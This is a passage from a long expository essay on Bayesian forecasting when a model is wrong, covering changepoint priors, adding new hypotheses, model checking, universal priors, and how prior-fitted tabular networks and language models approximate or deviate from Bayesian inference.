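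More data makes this forecaster more certain of the 0.8 coin, which is false. A forecaster who kept two thirds of the weight on the 0.8 coin and one third on the fair coin would forecast exactly 0.7. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain why Bayes' rule does not keep such a mixture. In effect, Bayes' rule chooses the weights that minimise

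average of the hypotheses' losses + (departure from the prior) / n

where n is the number of outcomes. With weights of two thirds and one third, the average of the two coins' losses is 0.95 bits, so putting everything on the 0.8 coin looks better. Their alternative minimises

loss of the average forecast + (departure from the prior) / n

The average forecast of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.88 bits, so this rule keeps the mixture. If one hypothesis is true, both rules converge on it.

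The alternative is harder to compute because an agent cannot get the new weights from the old weights and the latest outcome alone. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that avoids part of the work. An agent with little computing power can more simply add a few coins between 0.5 and 0.8.

Bayesian updating can also fail to converge. In *Just-in-time Bayesianism*, Nuño Sempere imagines a forecaster who thinks a fair coin's probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. Each head doubles the odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them. Sempere notes that the two hypotheses end up equally probable if heads and tails are equally common, but the two counts are seldom equal. After 10,000 tosses they differ by about 80 on average, and a difference of 80 gives odds of 2⁸⁰ to one. So the forecaster is nearly always almost certain of one false hypothesis,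 and occasionally switches to the other. Gelman and Shalizi trace this behaviour to a 1966 theorem by Berk.

Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, warn against taking too much comfort from convergence theorems. The theorems need much stronger conditions when the model is false than when it is true, and in problems with many unknowns, apparently minor details of the prior can change the conclusions. One condition, that the source of the data doesn't change, often fails outside the laboratory.

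### When conditions change

Suppose a machine breaks down on 10 of its first 100 days and on 10 of the next 20. A forecaster who assumes a constant breakdown rate, and considers every rate equally likely beforehand, uses Laplace's rule and gives a breakdown tomorrow a probability of 21/122, or 0.17. If the true probability is now 0.5 each day, the forecast would take about another 278 days to reach 0.4, because it gives each early day as much weight as each recent one.

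A prior that allows sudden changes does much better. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method that keeps a weight for each possible run length, the time since the last change. Each day, the run either grows by one day or starts again from zero. The forecaster makes a separate forecast for each run length and takes their weighted average, as *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) explains. For a run of 20 days with 10 breakdowns, Laplace's rule gives a breakdown probability of 11/22, or 0.5. After 120 days, the method needs about 120 weights.

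Comparing a constant rate with a single change after day 100 shows how the weights move. In the table, breakdowns occur on days 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, then on every second day from day 102. After a change, every new rate is equally likely. The change makes this record about 525 times as probable as a constant rate does, which is enough to overcome a low prior probability.

| Daily chance of a change | Forecast for day 121 | Most the prior can add to the loss over 100 calm days |
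| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.17 | 0 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.14 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 1.4 bits |

The last column follows from the regret bound. If the rate has a 1 in 100 chance of changing each day, the history with no changes in 100 days has a prior weight of 0.99⁹⁹, so the forecaster loses at most 1.4 bits more than one who correctly assumed a constant rate. Once the rate has risen to 0.5, forecasting 0.17 instead of 0.48 loses about 0.4 bits a day, so the forecaster who allowed for changes makes up the 1.4 bits within four days. After 1,000 days without a change, the maximum loss is 14.5 bits, which takes over a month to recover.

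Assuming a 1 in 10 daily chance of change would raise the ceiling to 15 bits for every 100 calm days, because the forecaster would keep discarding good data. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure of Gaussian Processes* (2019) confirms that a badly chosen chance of change makes forecasts worse. A forecaster who doesn't know how often conditions change can mix several values for that chance.

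The same idea works for any list of models. The Fixed Share algorithm allows the best model to change over time, and is an ordinary Bayesian mixture when the switching rate is zero. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) shows that, for a fixed number of switches, Fixed Share's regret grows only logarithmically with the length of the record. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) develops a version whose loss before any change stays close to that of a forecaster who assumes no change will occur.

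Repairing misspecification caused by change often takes little computation, provided that someone thought of the change in advance. But the repair helps only after the change has begun. It gives the forecaster on day 100 no warning that the machine is about to deteriorate, and Fixed Share works only if its list already includes a model that suits the new conditions.

### How errors grow with lead time

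A small error in a prior can become a large error in a long forecast. Suppose a company's sales start at 100 and grow by 2% a month, but a forecaster assumes 1%. After one month the forecast is only 1 too low, but after five years it is about 182 when actual sales are about 328.

| Lead time | Forecast | Actual sales | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 101 | 102 | 1% |
| 1 year | 113 | 127 | 11% |
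| 5 years | 182 | 328 | 45% |

Random variation can hide this mistake for years. If monthly growth varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, someone who knows the true average beats this forecaster by an average of only 0.03 bits per month. On a single forecast five years ahead, the average difference is 1.7 bits. Even a forecaster whose prior gave both growth rates equal weight would typically need about 100 months of data to favour the right one by seven to one. Until then, the forecaster should give a wide range for sales in five years.

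Some parts of a prior have almost no effect on short forecasts. Suppose two forecasters are confident, on day 100, that the machine's daily breakdown rate is 0.1 and that the rate has a 1% chance of changing each day. One thinks every new rate is equally likely, and the other expects new rates to average 0.1. Both give a breakdown tomorrow a probability of about 0.10. For a breakdown 100 days ahead, the first gives 0.35 and the second 0.10. A hundred days of good next-day forecasts provide almost no evidence about which forecaster is right.

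A model that forecasts well over short periods is more likely to do so over long ones if its errors fade instead of accumulating. Suppose a room's temperature closes half the gap to its normal level every hour, and a model adds an error of one degree each hour. The total error never exceeds two degrees, however far ahead the forecast reaches. Sales growth has no such pull towards a normal level, so the errors compound. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead for a different reason. The mechanism is stable, and they have tested their models over long intervals against centuries of records.

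A forecaster can also test a method directly at the lead time they care about, but this takes a lot of data. Thirty years of monthly records allow 360 tests of one-month forecasts but only six tests of five-year forecasts over periods that don't overlap. If growth was unusual in two of those six periods, the forecaster has little evidence for judging the method.

Such tests are still needed despite Hutter's result that forecasts several steps ahead also converge, because that result requires the truth to have positive prior weight. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, describe a stronger theorem, published by Blackwell and Dubins in 1962, which covers all future events, however distant, but has the same requirement. The sales forecaster's prior leaves out the truth, so the 1% error in the monthly forecasts never shrinks.

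### Who supplies the hypotheses

A forecaster who is unsure which prior is best can mix several. By the regret bound, an equal mixture of 20 candidate priors loses at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, more than the best of them on any record. This extra loss is small, but the mixture can include only priors that someone has listed.

*The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013) studies an agent that can consider only two models at a time. The agent forecasts with one and draws a challenger from a longer list. It keeps whichever has the higher posterior probability given all the data so far, then draws another challenger. Laskey proves that the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the list is finite, one model on it is correct, and the agent returns to every model infinitely often. This holds even if the agent draws the correct model very rarely. If no model is correct, the agent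 settles on the one with the lowest average log loss, much as a full mixture would.

This saves the agent a great deal of computation, but it must still remember all its data and run every challenger on them. Laskey also considers an agent that compares the two models only on new data from a trial period. This agent never settles permanently on the correct model, because chance results sometimes favor a challenger. Suppose the true coin is fair and the challenger is the coin with a 0.8 chance of heads, with equal priors. In a trial of ten tosses, the challenger wins if at least seven are heads, which happens 17% of the time. With 100 tosses, it wins less than one trial in 2,000. But longer trials also delay the replacement of a bad model, so Laskey suggests starting with short trials and lengthening them. In a slowly changing world where no model is correct, forgetting old data might even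 help.

In Sempere's just-in-time Bayesianism, an agent starts with a few hypotheses, searches for more only if these predict badly, and then recomputes its earlier inferences with the longer list. Sempere suspects that this method could eventually find the correct hypothesis for any computable source, but doesn't offer a proof, and admits that the method doesn't explain where new hypotheses come from. It could also miss slow drift, as with the sales forecaster, whose hypothesis never predicts badly enough in any one month to trigger a search.

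When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent has to decide how much weight to give it. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, imagine a food inspector with two hypotheses about a kitchen. Each dish has a 1% chance of containing salmonella if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The inspector tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one, but even a careless kitchen would produce this result with a probability of only 0.00032. The inspector then thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

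Standard Bayesian updating cannot give this idea any probability, because it had no prior weight. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis that covers everything not yet on the list. A new hypothesis takes its prior weight from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep their relative weights. The inspector can then apply the five tests to the new hypothesis. If the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated gets a prior weight of 1%, its posterior probability is about 98%, so the inspector has good reason to stop blaming the kitchen.

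Counting old evidence in this way is risky when people invent hypotheses to fit it. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, someone can propose a hypothesis that implies exactly those 20 results, followed by heads. Its likelihood is 1, compared with about one in a million for the fair coin, so a prior of one in a million gives it a posterior probability of about one half. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an endless supply of such hypotheses can keep an open-minded agent's forecasts wrong for ever, even if the true hypothesis is already among those it considers.

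In the repaired version, a new hypothesis gets no credit for data that came before it. The agent treats it as having predicted the past as well as the agent itself did, so it can gain weight only through later forecasts. If the total weight available to new hypotheses is also limited, this restores convergence of the next-outcome forecasts once someone has proposed the truth. But it also delays the food inspector. If the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated starts at 1%, the inspector needs three more positive tests before it becomes the more likely explanation.

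In *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents*, Fuchs and Hartmann (2024) argue that old evidence should count as much as new evidence. Their agent bases each theory's prior on how specific its predictions are, giving lower priors to theories that rule out more. It recalculates these priors whenever someone proposes a new theory, so the order of discovery makes no difference. They prove that, if the agent knows everything its theories imply about observations, it ranks those theories exactly as an ideal agent who knew every possible theory would. This holds even if all the agent's theories are false.

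That condition is hard to meet. In one of their examples, the agent overlooks a definite prediction made by the second of two theories. It gives the first theory a probability of 0.40, when the ideal agent would give it 0.62, so it ranks the two theories in the wrong order. Their priors also don't fully remove the risk from hypotheses made to fit the data. If the agent considers only the 20 tosses, the hypothesis that fits them exactly has 2⁻²⁰ of the fair coin's prior weight, which cancels its advantage in likelihood and leaves the two equally probable. Considering further tosses that the hypothesis predicts with certainty would reduce its prior weight.

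Whether to count old evidence for a hypothesis should depend on where the hypothesis came from. Contaminated test strips are a familiar problem, and the inspector could have listed them beforehand, so the five tests are good evidence of contamination. Nobody would have listed that exact sequence of 20 tosses before seeing it, so the tosses are not good evidence for a hypothesis made to fit them. A forecaster who knows the domain can often judge whether a hypothesis could have been listed beforehand, but an automatic search needs a strict rule.

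### Checking a model without a rival

A correct ranking of false theories doesn't show whether the best of them is any good. Gelman and Shalizi recommend testing the fitted model. The statistician draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. If the simulated data sets differ from the real one in some important respect, the model is faulty in that respect.

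For the machine, the posterior of the constant-rate model centres on a rate of about 0.17. The real record has at least ten breakdowns in its last 20 days, which happens in only about one simulated record in 500. This is strong evidence against a constant rate, even if the forecaster has no other model to offer. The posterior cannot reveal this problem, because it contains only constant rates and so always gives them a total probability of 100%.

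Choosing the test after seeing the data weakens the evidence. The record contains six 20-day periods, and if a cluster in any of them would have seemed equally striking, the forecaster should multiply the probability by about six, to roughly 1%. Bruinsma and colleagues, who favour model checking, also warn that using the same data to build and test a model requires care.

Such checks led Gelman and colleagues to improve their models of American elections, though they never calculated the probability that any of the models was true. The first model gave each state its own level of Republican support but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. A model with a separate income effect for each state showed that the gap in Republican support between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor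 states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they later added ethnic groups and data from the 2008 election, that model did not fit either, and they expanded it again.

Comparing two posteriors can also reveal faults in a model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) computes both the ordinary posterior and the predictively oriented one. They are almost identical when the model is right and clearly different when it is wrong. Computing both takes about twice as long as computing the ordinary posterior alone, which is feasible for many agents, but the comparison doesn't show what to change in the model.

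Statisticians check their models and revise those that fail, which answers much of the objection that domain-specific priors leave a forecaster stuck with false assumptions. But in Gelman's case a person looked at the graphs and thought of the new model, and an artificial agent working alone would have to do both. Checks also cover only the conditions and lead times in the record, so a model that passes every test on day 100 can still fail on day 101.

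### Whether an all-inclusive prior avoids the problem

A defender of universal prediction can say that all these repairs are needed only because the original prior left out possibilities. The universal prior already gives some weight to a machine that deteriorates on day 100, to sales growth of 2% and to contaminated test strips. If the source is computable, the prior includes it, so the agent never needs to add a hypothesis or decide whether old evidence supports the addition. Gelman and Shalizi accept that a Bayesian who never revises the model needs a prior that covers every possibility, but conclude that nobody can have one.

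Putnam argued that every computable prediction method fails to learn some computable pattern, so the universal prior avoids misspecification only for an agent that no one can build. Real agents have to choose among incomplete priors, and a broader one is better only if the extra hypotheses are worth the computation.

For the machine, the amount of computation depends heavily on the prior. Specifying the day of the change and both breakdown rates to the nearest tenth takes about 13 bits. If the instructions for using these numbers take another 20 bits, a search through all programs in order of length must try billions before it reaches the one that describes this change. The prior designed for sudden changes covers the same possibility with about 120 weights, because its designer already knew that machines can deteriorate suddenly. That prior would be useless for most of the other patterns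 the search covers.

A universal prior would not remove the difficulty with long forecasts either. After 100 calm days, programs that predict the machine will continue as before and programs that predict it will soon deteriorate can both fit the record. Their relative weights depend on the reference machine used to define the prior, and no observation so far distinguishes between them.

The universalist is right that an agent needs some way to consider hypotheses outside its first list. Reserving 1% of the prior weight for later hypotheses barely worsens its forecasts, but the delay in adding them can do more harm. Suppose the constant-rate forecaster thinks on day 120 that the rate might now be 0.5, gives this hypothesis the reserved 1%, and follows Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule. If the machine continues to break down every other day, the new hypothesis takes about 19 days to overtake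 the old one. The forecaster who allowed for sudden changes from the start already gives a breakdown on day 121 a probability of 0.48.

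## What trained neural networks show about narrow and broad priors

The prior for sudden changes takes little computation to use because its designers found a quick way to update 120 weights, but most priors have no such shortcut. Amortised inference instead does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network on simulated data until it can give approximate Bayesian forecasts in one pass. The most successful of these networks use narrow priors that people designed for ordinary tables of data. Networks with broader priors also work. Researchers have trained some on the output of random programs, which gives them a prior much closer to Solomonoff's, and language models learn from a vast range of human writing.

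### How a network learns to imitate a prior

Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks in 2021. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the chosen prior and use it to generate a data set.
2. Hide one outcome, feed the rest of the data into the network, and read off the probability it gives to each possible value of the hidden outcome.
3. Change the network's parameters slightly, in the direction that reduces its log loss on the hidden outcome.
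4. Start again with a new hypothesis, and repeat this for millions of data sets.

After training, the parameters stay fixed. A forecaster gives the network a real data set and a new case, and the network outputs a forecast for that case.

None of these steps calculates a posterior, but they still push the network towards Bayesian forecasts. Suppose the training data come from the box of three coins, with ten visible tosses and an eleventh hidden. In a million simulated records, about 115,000 have eight heads in the first ten tosses, and the hidden toss is heads in about 88,000 of those. The visible tosses in these records differ only in their order, which doesn't help predict the hidden toss, so the network does best to give the same answer for all of them. The best answer is the actual proportion of heads, 0.76, which is also what Bayes' rule gave for the next toss. It gives an average loss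 of 0.792 bits, compared with 0.798 for an answer of 0.80 and 0.806 for 0.70.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, prove the general result:

network's expected loss = posterior predictive's expected loss + expected divergence

The divergence is the extra log loss from using the network's forecast when outcomes follow the posterior predictive distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the network's forecast matches that distribution, so the posterior predictive distribution minimises the training loss. The proof works because the simulation draws each hypothesis from the prior before generating data, so the hidden outcome follows the posterior predictive distribution given the visible data.

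This result applies to a perfectly trained network. A real network has a limited number of parameters and is trained on a limited number of data sets, and training may not find the best available solution.

### The priors behind TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3

Nobody can list all the processes that produce tables, so designers generate random ones. A program creates a random diagram of variables connected by arrows, like the Bayesian networks described earlier. It gives each variable a random function that computes its value from some noise and the variables that point to it. Statisticians call the diagram and its functions a structural causal model. The program then picks some variables as the table's columns and one as the outcome to predict, and hides the rest.

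Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, trained a network with about 28 million parameters on some 35 million of these synthetic data sets. The training tables had at most 60,000 rows and 100 columns, but the network can process a table with a million rows and 500 columns. Without any tuning, it outperformed the previous leader on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets. The previous leader combined several tuned versions of an earlier network that had also trained on real data. When Qu and colleagues trained their network with its predecessor's prior, performance dropped substantially, so the choice of prior accounts for much of the network's success.

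Training took the equivalent of 24.5 days on one H100 graphics processor. If the alternative is four hours of tuning for each new table on similar hardware, the training saves computing time overall after about 150 tables. A forecaster with a single table benefits only because someone else has already done the training.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a larger network, released that May. The company tested it on tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns, 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or 1,000 rows and 20,000 columns. The main alternatives to TabPFN-3 are boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees fitted to one data set and had been the standard method for tabular data for decades. AutoGluon, another alternative, combines many kinds of model. The table gives the share of TabArena comparisons that TabPFN-3 won, with and without a "thinking" mode that uses extra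 computation for each forecast.

| Rival | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, tuned and combined | over 80% | over 93% |
| AutoGluon, tuned for four hours | 56% | 69% |

Much of the progress between versions came from changes to the prior. TabPFN-2.5 struggled with rapidly oscillating patterns, so the designers added better oscillating functions to the simulator. They also added spatial patterns, processes that unfold over time, and tasks in which the test cases lie outside the range of the visible ones. The last addition lets the network continue a trend beyond the observed data, which most tree-based methods can't do.

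Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the successor, released in September, which accepts tables with a million rows and up to 6,000 columns. Its strongest version ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena and wins 96% of comparisons with RealMLP, the best rival that trains only on the data set in question. On a more varied benchmark, BeyondArena, it wins 79% of comparisons with RealMLP. Some BeyondArena tasks require predictions for a later period than the visible data, or for a group that the data don't include, such as a new hospital. Networks tuned separately for each data set still lead on very large tables and on those tasks, though TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on those tasks when the table has at most 100,000 rows.

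Methods fitted to one data set also outperform TabPFN-3 in some ordinary medical applications. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that boosted trees score 0.819 on one collection of intensive-care records and 0.792 on another, while TabPFN-3 scores 0.792 and 0.759. TabPFN-3 scores higher on smaller data sets about diabetes and heart disease.

These networks use priors that are far narrower than the set of all programs but much broader than the local facts in Norton's theory. The same prior is used for data from hospitals, banks and weather stations, though it contains no facts about any of them. The networks' success is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the local view, on which every domain needs its own prior. But people, not the networks, discovered that tables often contain oscillations or trends over time, and added these patterns to the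 simulator after noticing that the networks failed on them.

Forecasting results give some further support to broad training. A version of TabPFN-3 specialised for time series ranked second on fev-bench, a forecasting benchmark. The general TabPFN-3.5 beat that version without special training on time series. TabPFN-3.5 is also about four times as large as its predecessor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a broader prior.

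### Prior error, context error and amortisation error

A network can forecast badly on real data for several reasons, which need different fixes. Hülskamp and colleagues compare the network with an imaginary forecaster who knows exactly which process generated the data. They divide the network's extra loss relative to this forecaster into prior error, context error and amortisation error, which are easiest to see with the coins.

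| Error | Example with the three coins | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior error | The real coin lands heads with probability 0.7, which no coin in the box does | A better prior |
| Context error | Ten tosses do not settle which coin it is, so the exact forecast is 0.76 when the coin's true value is 0.8 | More data |
| Amortisation error | The network answers 0.74 when the exact forecast is 0.76 | Better training |

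The full formula has more terms, because the prior can differ from the real world in several ways:

extra loss = coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Here λ is the share of real tasks that the prior can generate. Coverage, transport and off-support make up the prior error. Coverage measures how far real tasks are from the closest task that the prior can generate, like the gap between 0.7 and the bias of the nearest coin in the prior.

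The transport term accounts for differences between how common tasks are in the prior and in real use. Suppose half the tasks in the prior are easy, with an extra loss of 0.02 bits, and half are hard, with an extra loss of 0.10 bits. The average is 0.06 bits. If 80% of the tasks in real use are hard, the average rises to 0.084 bits, so the transport term is 0.024 bits. The term would be negative if most real tasks were easy, so a prior that gives its hypotheses the wrong weights is not always harmful.

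For tasks that the prior never generates, the off-support term compares the network's forecasts with those of the closest task that the prior does generate. This term can also be negative, when a network generalises beyond its prior. Nobody has yet measured the three parts of the prior error for these networks, so we can't tell from a good benchmark score how well the prior matches the world.

### How close the networks come to exact inference

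To measure amortisation error, researchers need the exact posterior predictive distribution. They can't calculate it for the priors behind TabICLv2 or TabPFN-3, because the hidden variables, discontinuous functions and filters that reject some data sets make the likelihoods intractable. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a simpler prior, in which a small neural network with random weights turns four columns into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In one version the columns are normally distributed, and in another they come from the more realistic generator behind TabICL.

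They trained networks with the TabICLv2 design on this prior and compared them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the exact answer. For each of 512 test tasks, they ran 24 chains of 60,000 steps each. The sampling method's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the networks' for records from 4 to 4,096 rows long.

With 1,024 rows or more, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for over 80% of the total remaining divergence from the reference. Most of these inputs were close to the boundary between the two outcomes. With 4,096 rows, the network's forecast fell outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of inputs. For a network that had seen fewer large tables in training, the share was two thirds. Both networks were still well calibrated overall, so checking only whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time would not reveal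 these errors.

Rare inputs are hard for the network because they barely affect its training loss. If an input appears in one of every 10,000 training data sets, a one-bit error on it adds only 0.0001 bits to the average loss. To test this directly, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they multiplied the values in the columns by 1.5, 2 or 3. This made the values unusual compared with the training data but left the rule that generated the outcomes unchanged. An exact Bayesian with the same prior over rules would have no more difficulty than the sampling method did. The network's forecasts moved further from the reference as the multiplier grew, at every record length from 64 rows upwards.

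This pattern is consistent with the hardness results for Bayesian networks. Those theorems show that no fast method is accurate on every input unless P equals NP, but training rewards average accuracy. A network can avoid much of the computation that inference requires if it performs poorly on inputs that are rare in its training data. This tradeoff suits an agent whose problems resemble the simulations, but not one that often meets unusual problems.

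More training data doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers trained several small networks with the same design, each on its own simulated data. As the amount of data grew, the error due to limited data fell by a factor of 30 to 50. But beyond about 10,000 data sets, the share of real test cases on which two TabICLv2 networks predicted different outcomes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%.

Averaging the networks' forecasts helps for the same reason that a mixture predictor works. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to the outcome that occurs. Their losses average 0.44 bits, but their average forecast of 0.75 has a loss of 0.42 bits. On TabArena, the combined forecasts of eight full-size networks, each trained for 27.5% of the usual number of steps, came close to the official TabICLv2, with a rating of 1,552 against 1,575. Training all eight took more than twice as many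 steps as training the official model, although they could be trained at the same time.

The study gives good evidence that a trained network can closely imitate exact inference for a suitable prior, at least on typical data. But its reference is itself an approximation, and the network outperformed that reference on the largest tables in a related test with numerical outcomes. The study also covers only two network designs.

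Even with exact inference, a broad prior can make an estimate converge more slowly. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel, 2026) studies networks that estimate a single quantity, such as the average blood pressure of a group when doctors measured only some of its members. The estimate depends on how blood pressure varies with the other variables in the data. A more diverse prior allows more forms for that relationship, so the estimated average can take more data to approach the truth. The researchers restore the speed of standard statistical estimators by correcting the training targets or adjusting the prior for the chosen quantity. This result doesn't contradict the regret bound, which concerns the total loss over a series of forecasts, not how fast a single estimate converges.

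A network can also be useful well outside the tasks it was trained on. Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, used an earlier version of TabPFN to infer the settings of scientific simulators from their output. They compared three methods, each with 10,000 simulations. Using TabPFN directly to draw samples from the posterior gave the best results on 11 of the 17 tasks.

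They also tried using TabPFN only to summarise the simulator's output for a second network. The summaries often kept accurate information about each setting separately but captured less well how the settings depend on one another. In a model of predators and prey, for example, the data may be consistent with birth and death rates that are both high or both low, but not with one high and the other low. Someone who knew only the range of each rate would accept combinations that the data rule out.

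### Networks trained on random programs

The same training procedure works with a much broader prior. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal Turing machine, stopping each program after a limited number of steps. By the theorem about log loss, a perfect network would make the same forecasts as a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior. The researchers concluded that such data can teach networks general strategies for prediction.

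*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves that a low average loss can hide bad forecasts on individual tasks. This danger is especially great for a prior this broad. A particular 25-bit program comes up about once in 34 million random draws, which is roughly the number of data sets used to train TabICLv2, and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion. Almost every long program is therefore rare, and Hülskamp and colleagues found the worst approximation in rare cases. A network may still predict the output of a program that was not in its training data if the program resembles others that were, but this would depend on how the network generalises, which Solomonoff's theory does not describe.

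A narrower prior lets its designer concentrate the same amount of training on fewer kinds of pattern. A designer who knows that rapid oscillations matter can include them in one of every hundred data sets, instead of waiting for random programs to produce them. Training on random programs can prepare a network for patterns that no designer thought of, though it works much better for patterns produced by short programs than for those that require long ones.

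### Whether a preference for simple functions is universal

Networks may favour simple patterns even before training. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues examined networks that take several yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations of values, so a function is a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, and most have no pattern. If a network were equally likely to compute any of them, it could not learn from examples, just as the forager could not learn which berries were poisonous.

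Mingard and colleagues chose the network's parameters at random and recorded which function resulted. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−complexity), with complexity measured by how much Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, could shorten the list of the function's outputs. A function whose compressed list was ten bits shorter was therefore about a thousand times as probable. The result hardly depended on how they drew the parameters, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

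Mingard and colleagues point out that the formula resembles Solomonoff's prior. In both, every hypothesis remains possible, but simpler ones get exponentially more weight. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this preference helps explain why large networks generalise well, because real data often have simple patterns.

Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating this prior as a stand-in for the universal one. Any computable predictor corresponds to some way of compressing data, so every predictor favours whatever its own compression method makes short. A preference for simplicity in this sense doesn't distinguish good predictors from bad ones. The study identifies one inductive bias, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

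The digits of π show how much the two kinds of simplicity can differ. A short program can print them, so Solomonoff's prior gives them a high weight. Lempel–Ziv compression relies on repeated strings, and the digits of π have no repetition it can use, so it compresses them about as well as random digits. A prior that followed Lempel–Ziv complexity exactly might not include the rule for π as a separate hypothesis. Even if it did, a learner with that prior would need a very long record to favour the rule over random noise.

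Sterkenburg is right about universality, but the finding is not trivial. The networks favour functions that compress well even when researchers change the distribution of the parameters, although nobody designed them to do so and the bias could have been absent. This helps to explain how a system can learn in many domains without a separate prior for each, but it does not show that the system could learn any computable pattern.

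### How language models update

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text by minimizing log loss, so the same theorem applies. A perfect model would forecast each passage with the posterior predictive distribution for the process that produced its training text. Its statements about probability may still break Bayes' rule, because people who write about evidence often do. Further training to make the model a useful assistant also changes what it learns to do.

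Tests of the models' stated beliefs give mixed results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the answers of GPT-4o and Claude with what Bayes' rule implies, given each model's own priors and likelihoods. In one scenario both models came close, as people had in an earlier study, though their deviations from Bayes' rule were statistically significant. In another, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite because it judged the evidence impossible under the alternative hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires certainty, but only 75.4% of GPT-4o's final probabilities were 95% or higher, so in over a fifth of cases it was less confident than Bayes' rule required.

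In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the beliefs of large models correlated moderately with Bayesian predictions, but every model deviated from them, even when told to follow Bayes' rule.

Other tests check whether a series of forecasts is coherent. With the three coins, the probability of heads starts at 0.5, rises to 0.62 after a head and falls to 0.38 after a tail. The two results are equally likely, so the average of the new forecasts equals the old one. Every Bayesian forecaster has this property, since otherwise it could predict which way its forecast would move on average. Hülskamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fabian Falck and colleagues that found violations of this property in language models.

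The length of the record also matters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures how closely changes in a model's beliefs follow Bayes' rule during strategic games. The models' updates were approximately Bayesian at first but became less so as the games went on, whereas an exact Bayesian would keep following the rule as the record grew.

*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) separates learning about a hidden quantity from using it to forecast. It tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns of conversation. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden quantity, and sometimes matched the exact posterior, but their forecasts did not reliably improve as a result. This is like correctly concluding that the 0.8 coin is the most probable of the three, but still giving heads a probability of 0.5. The tested models were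 smaller than the strongest models of 2026, which may behave differently.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a conversation. It adds that current models could already make complex updates with suitable tools. For example, a model could draw on its broad training to write down eight hypotheses about a machine's breakdowns, choose their prior weights, and run a short program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The model would then forecast with a small local prior, but it could write a new one for each problem. This is a promising way to supply the hypotheses, although the forecasts would still suffer if the model left out an important one.

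A forecaster who misapplies Bayes' rule can still predict better than one who applies it perfectly to a bad base rate. Suppose 10% of machines fail within a year, and a warning light is four times as likely to come on in a machine that will fail. If the light comes on, the correct probability of failure is about 31%. A forecaster who knows the base rate but treats the light as only twice as likely in a machine that will fail says 18%, and has an expected loss of 0.96 bits. One who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but starts from a base rate of 50% says 80%, and has an expected loss of 1.71 bits. A language model that has learned many base rates could therefore forecast better than a more coherent rival. To compare its skill with that of human experts, researchers need to test it on events that happened after its training data ended, since the data may otherwise contain the answers. They also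 need to score short and long lead times separately, because good forecasts for next week may hide bad ones for next year.

### Telling a broad prior from general inference

A network with a broad learned prior can forecast a pattern well because its training happened to cover it. Given enough data, a system capable of general inference would also learn patterns its training did not cover. Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish the two, because nobody knows what share of the benchmark tasks the network's prior can generate.

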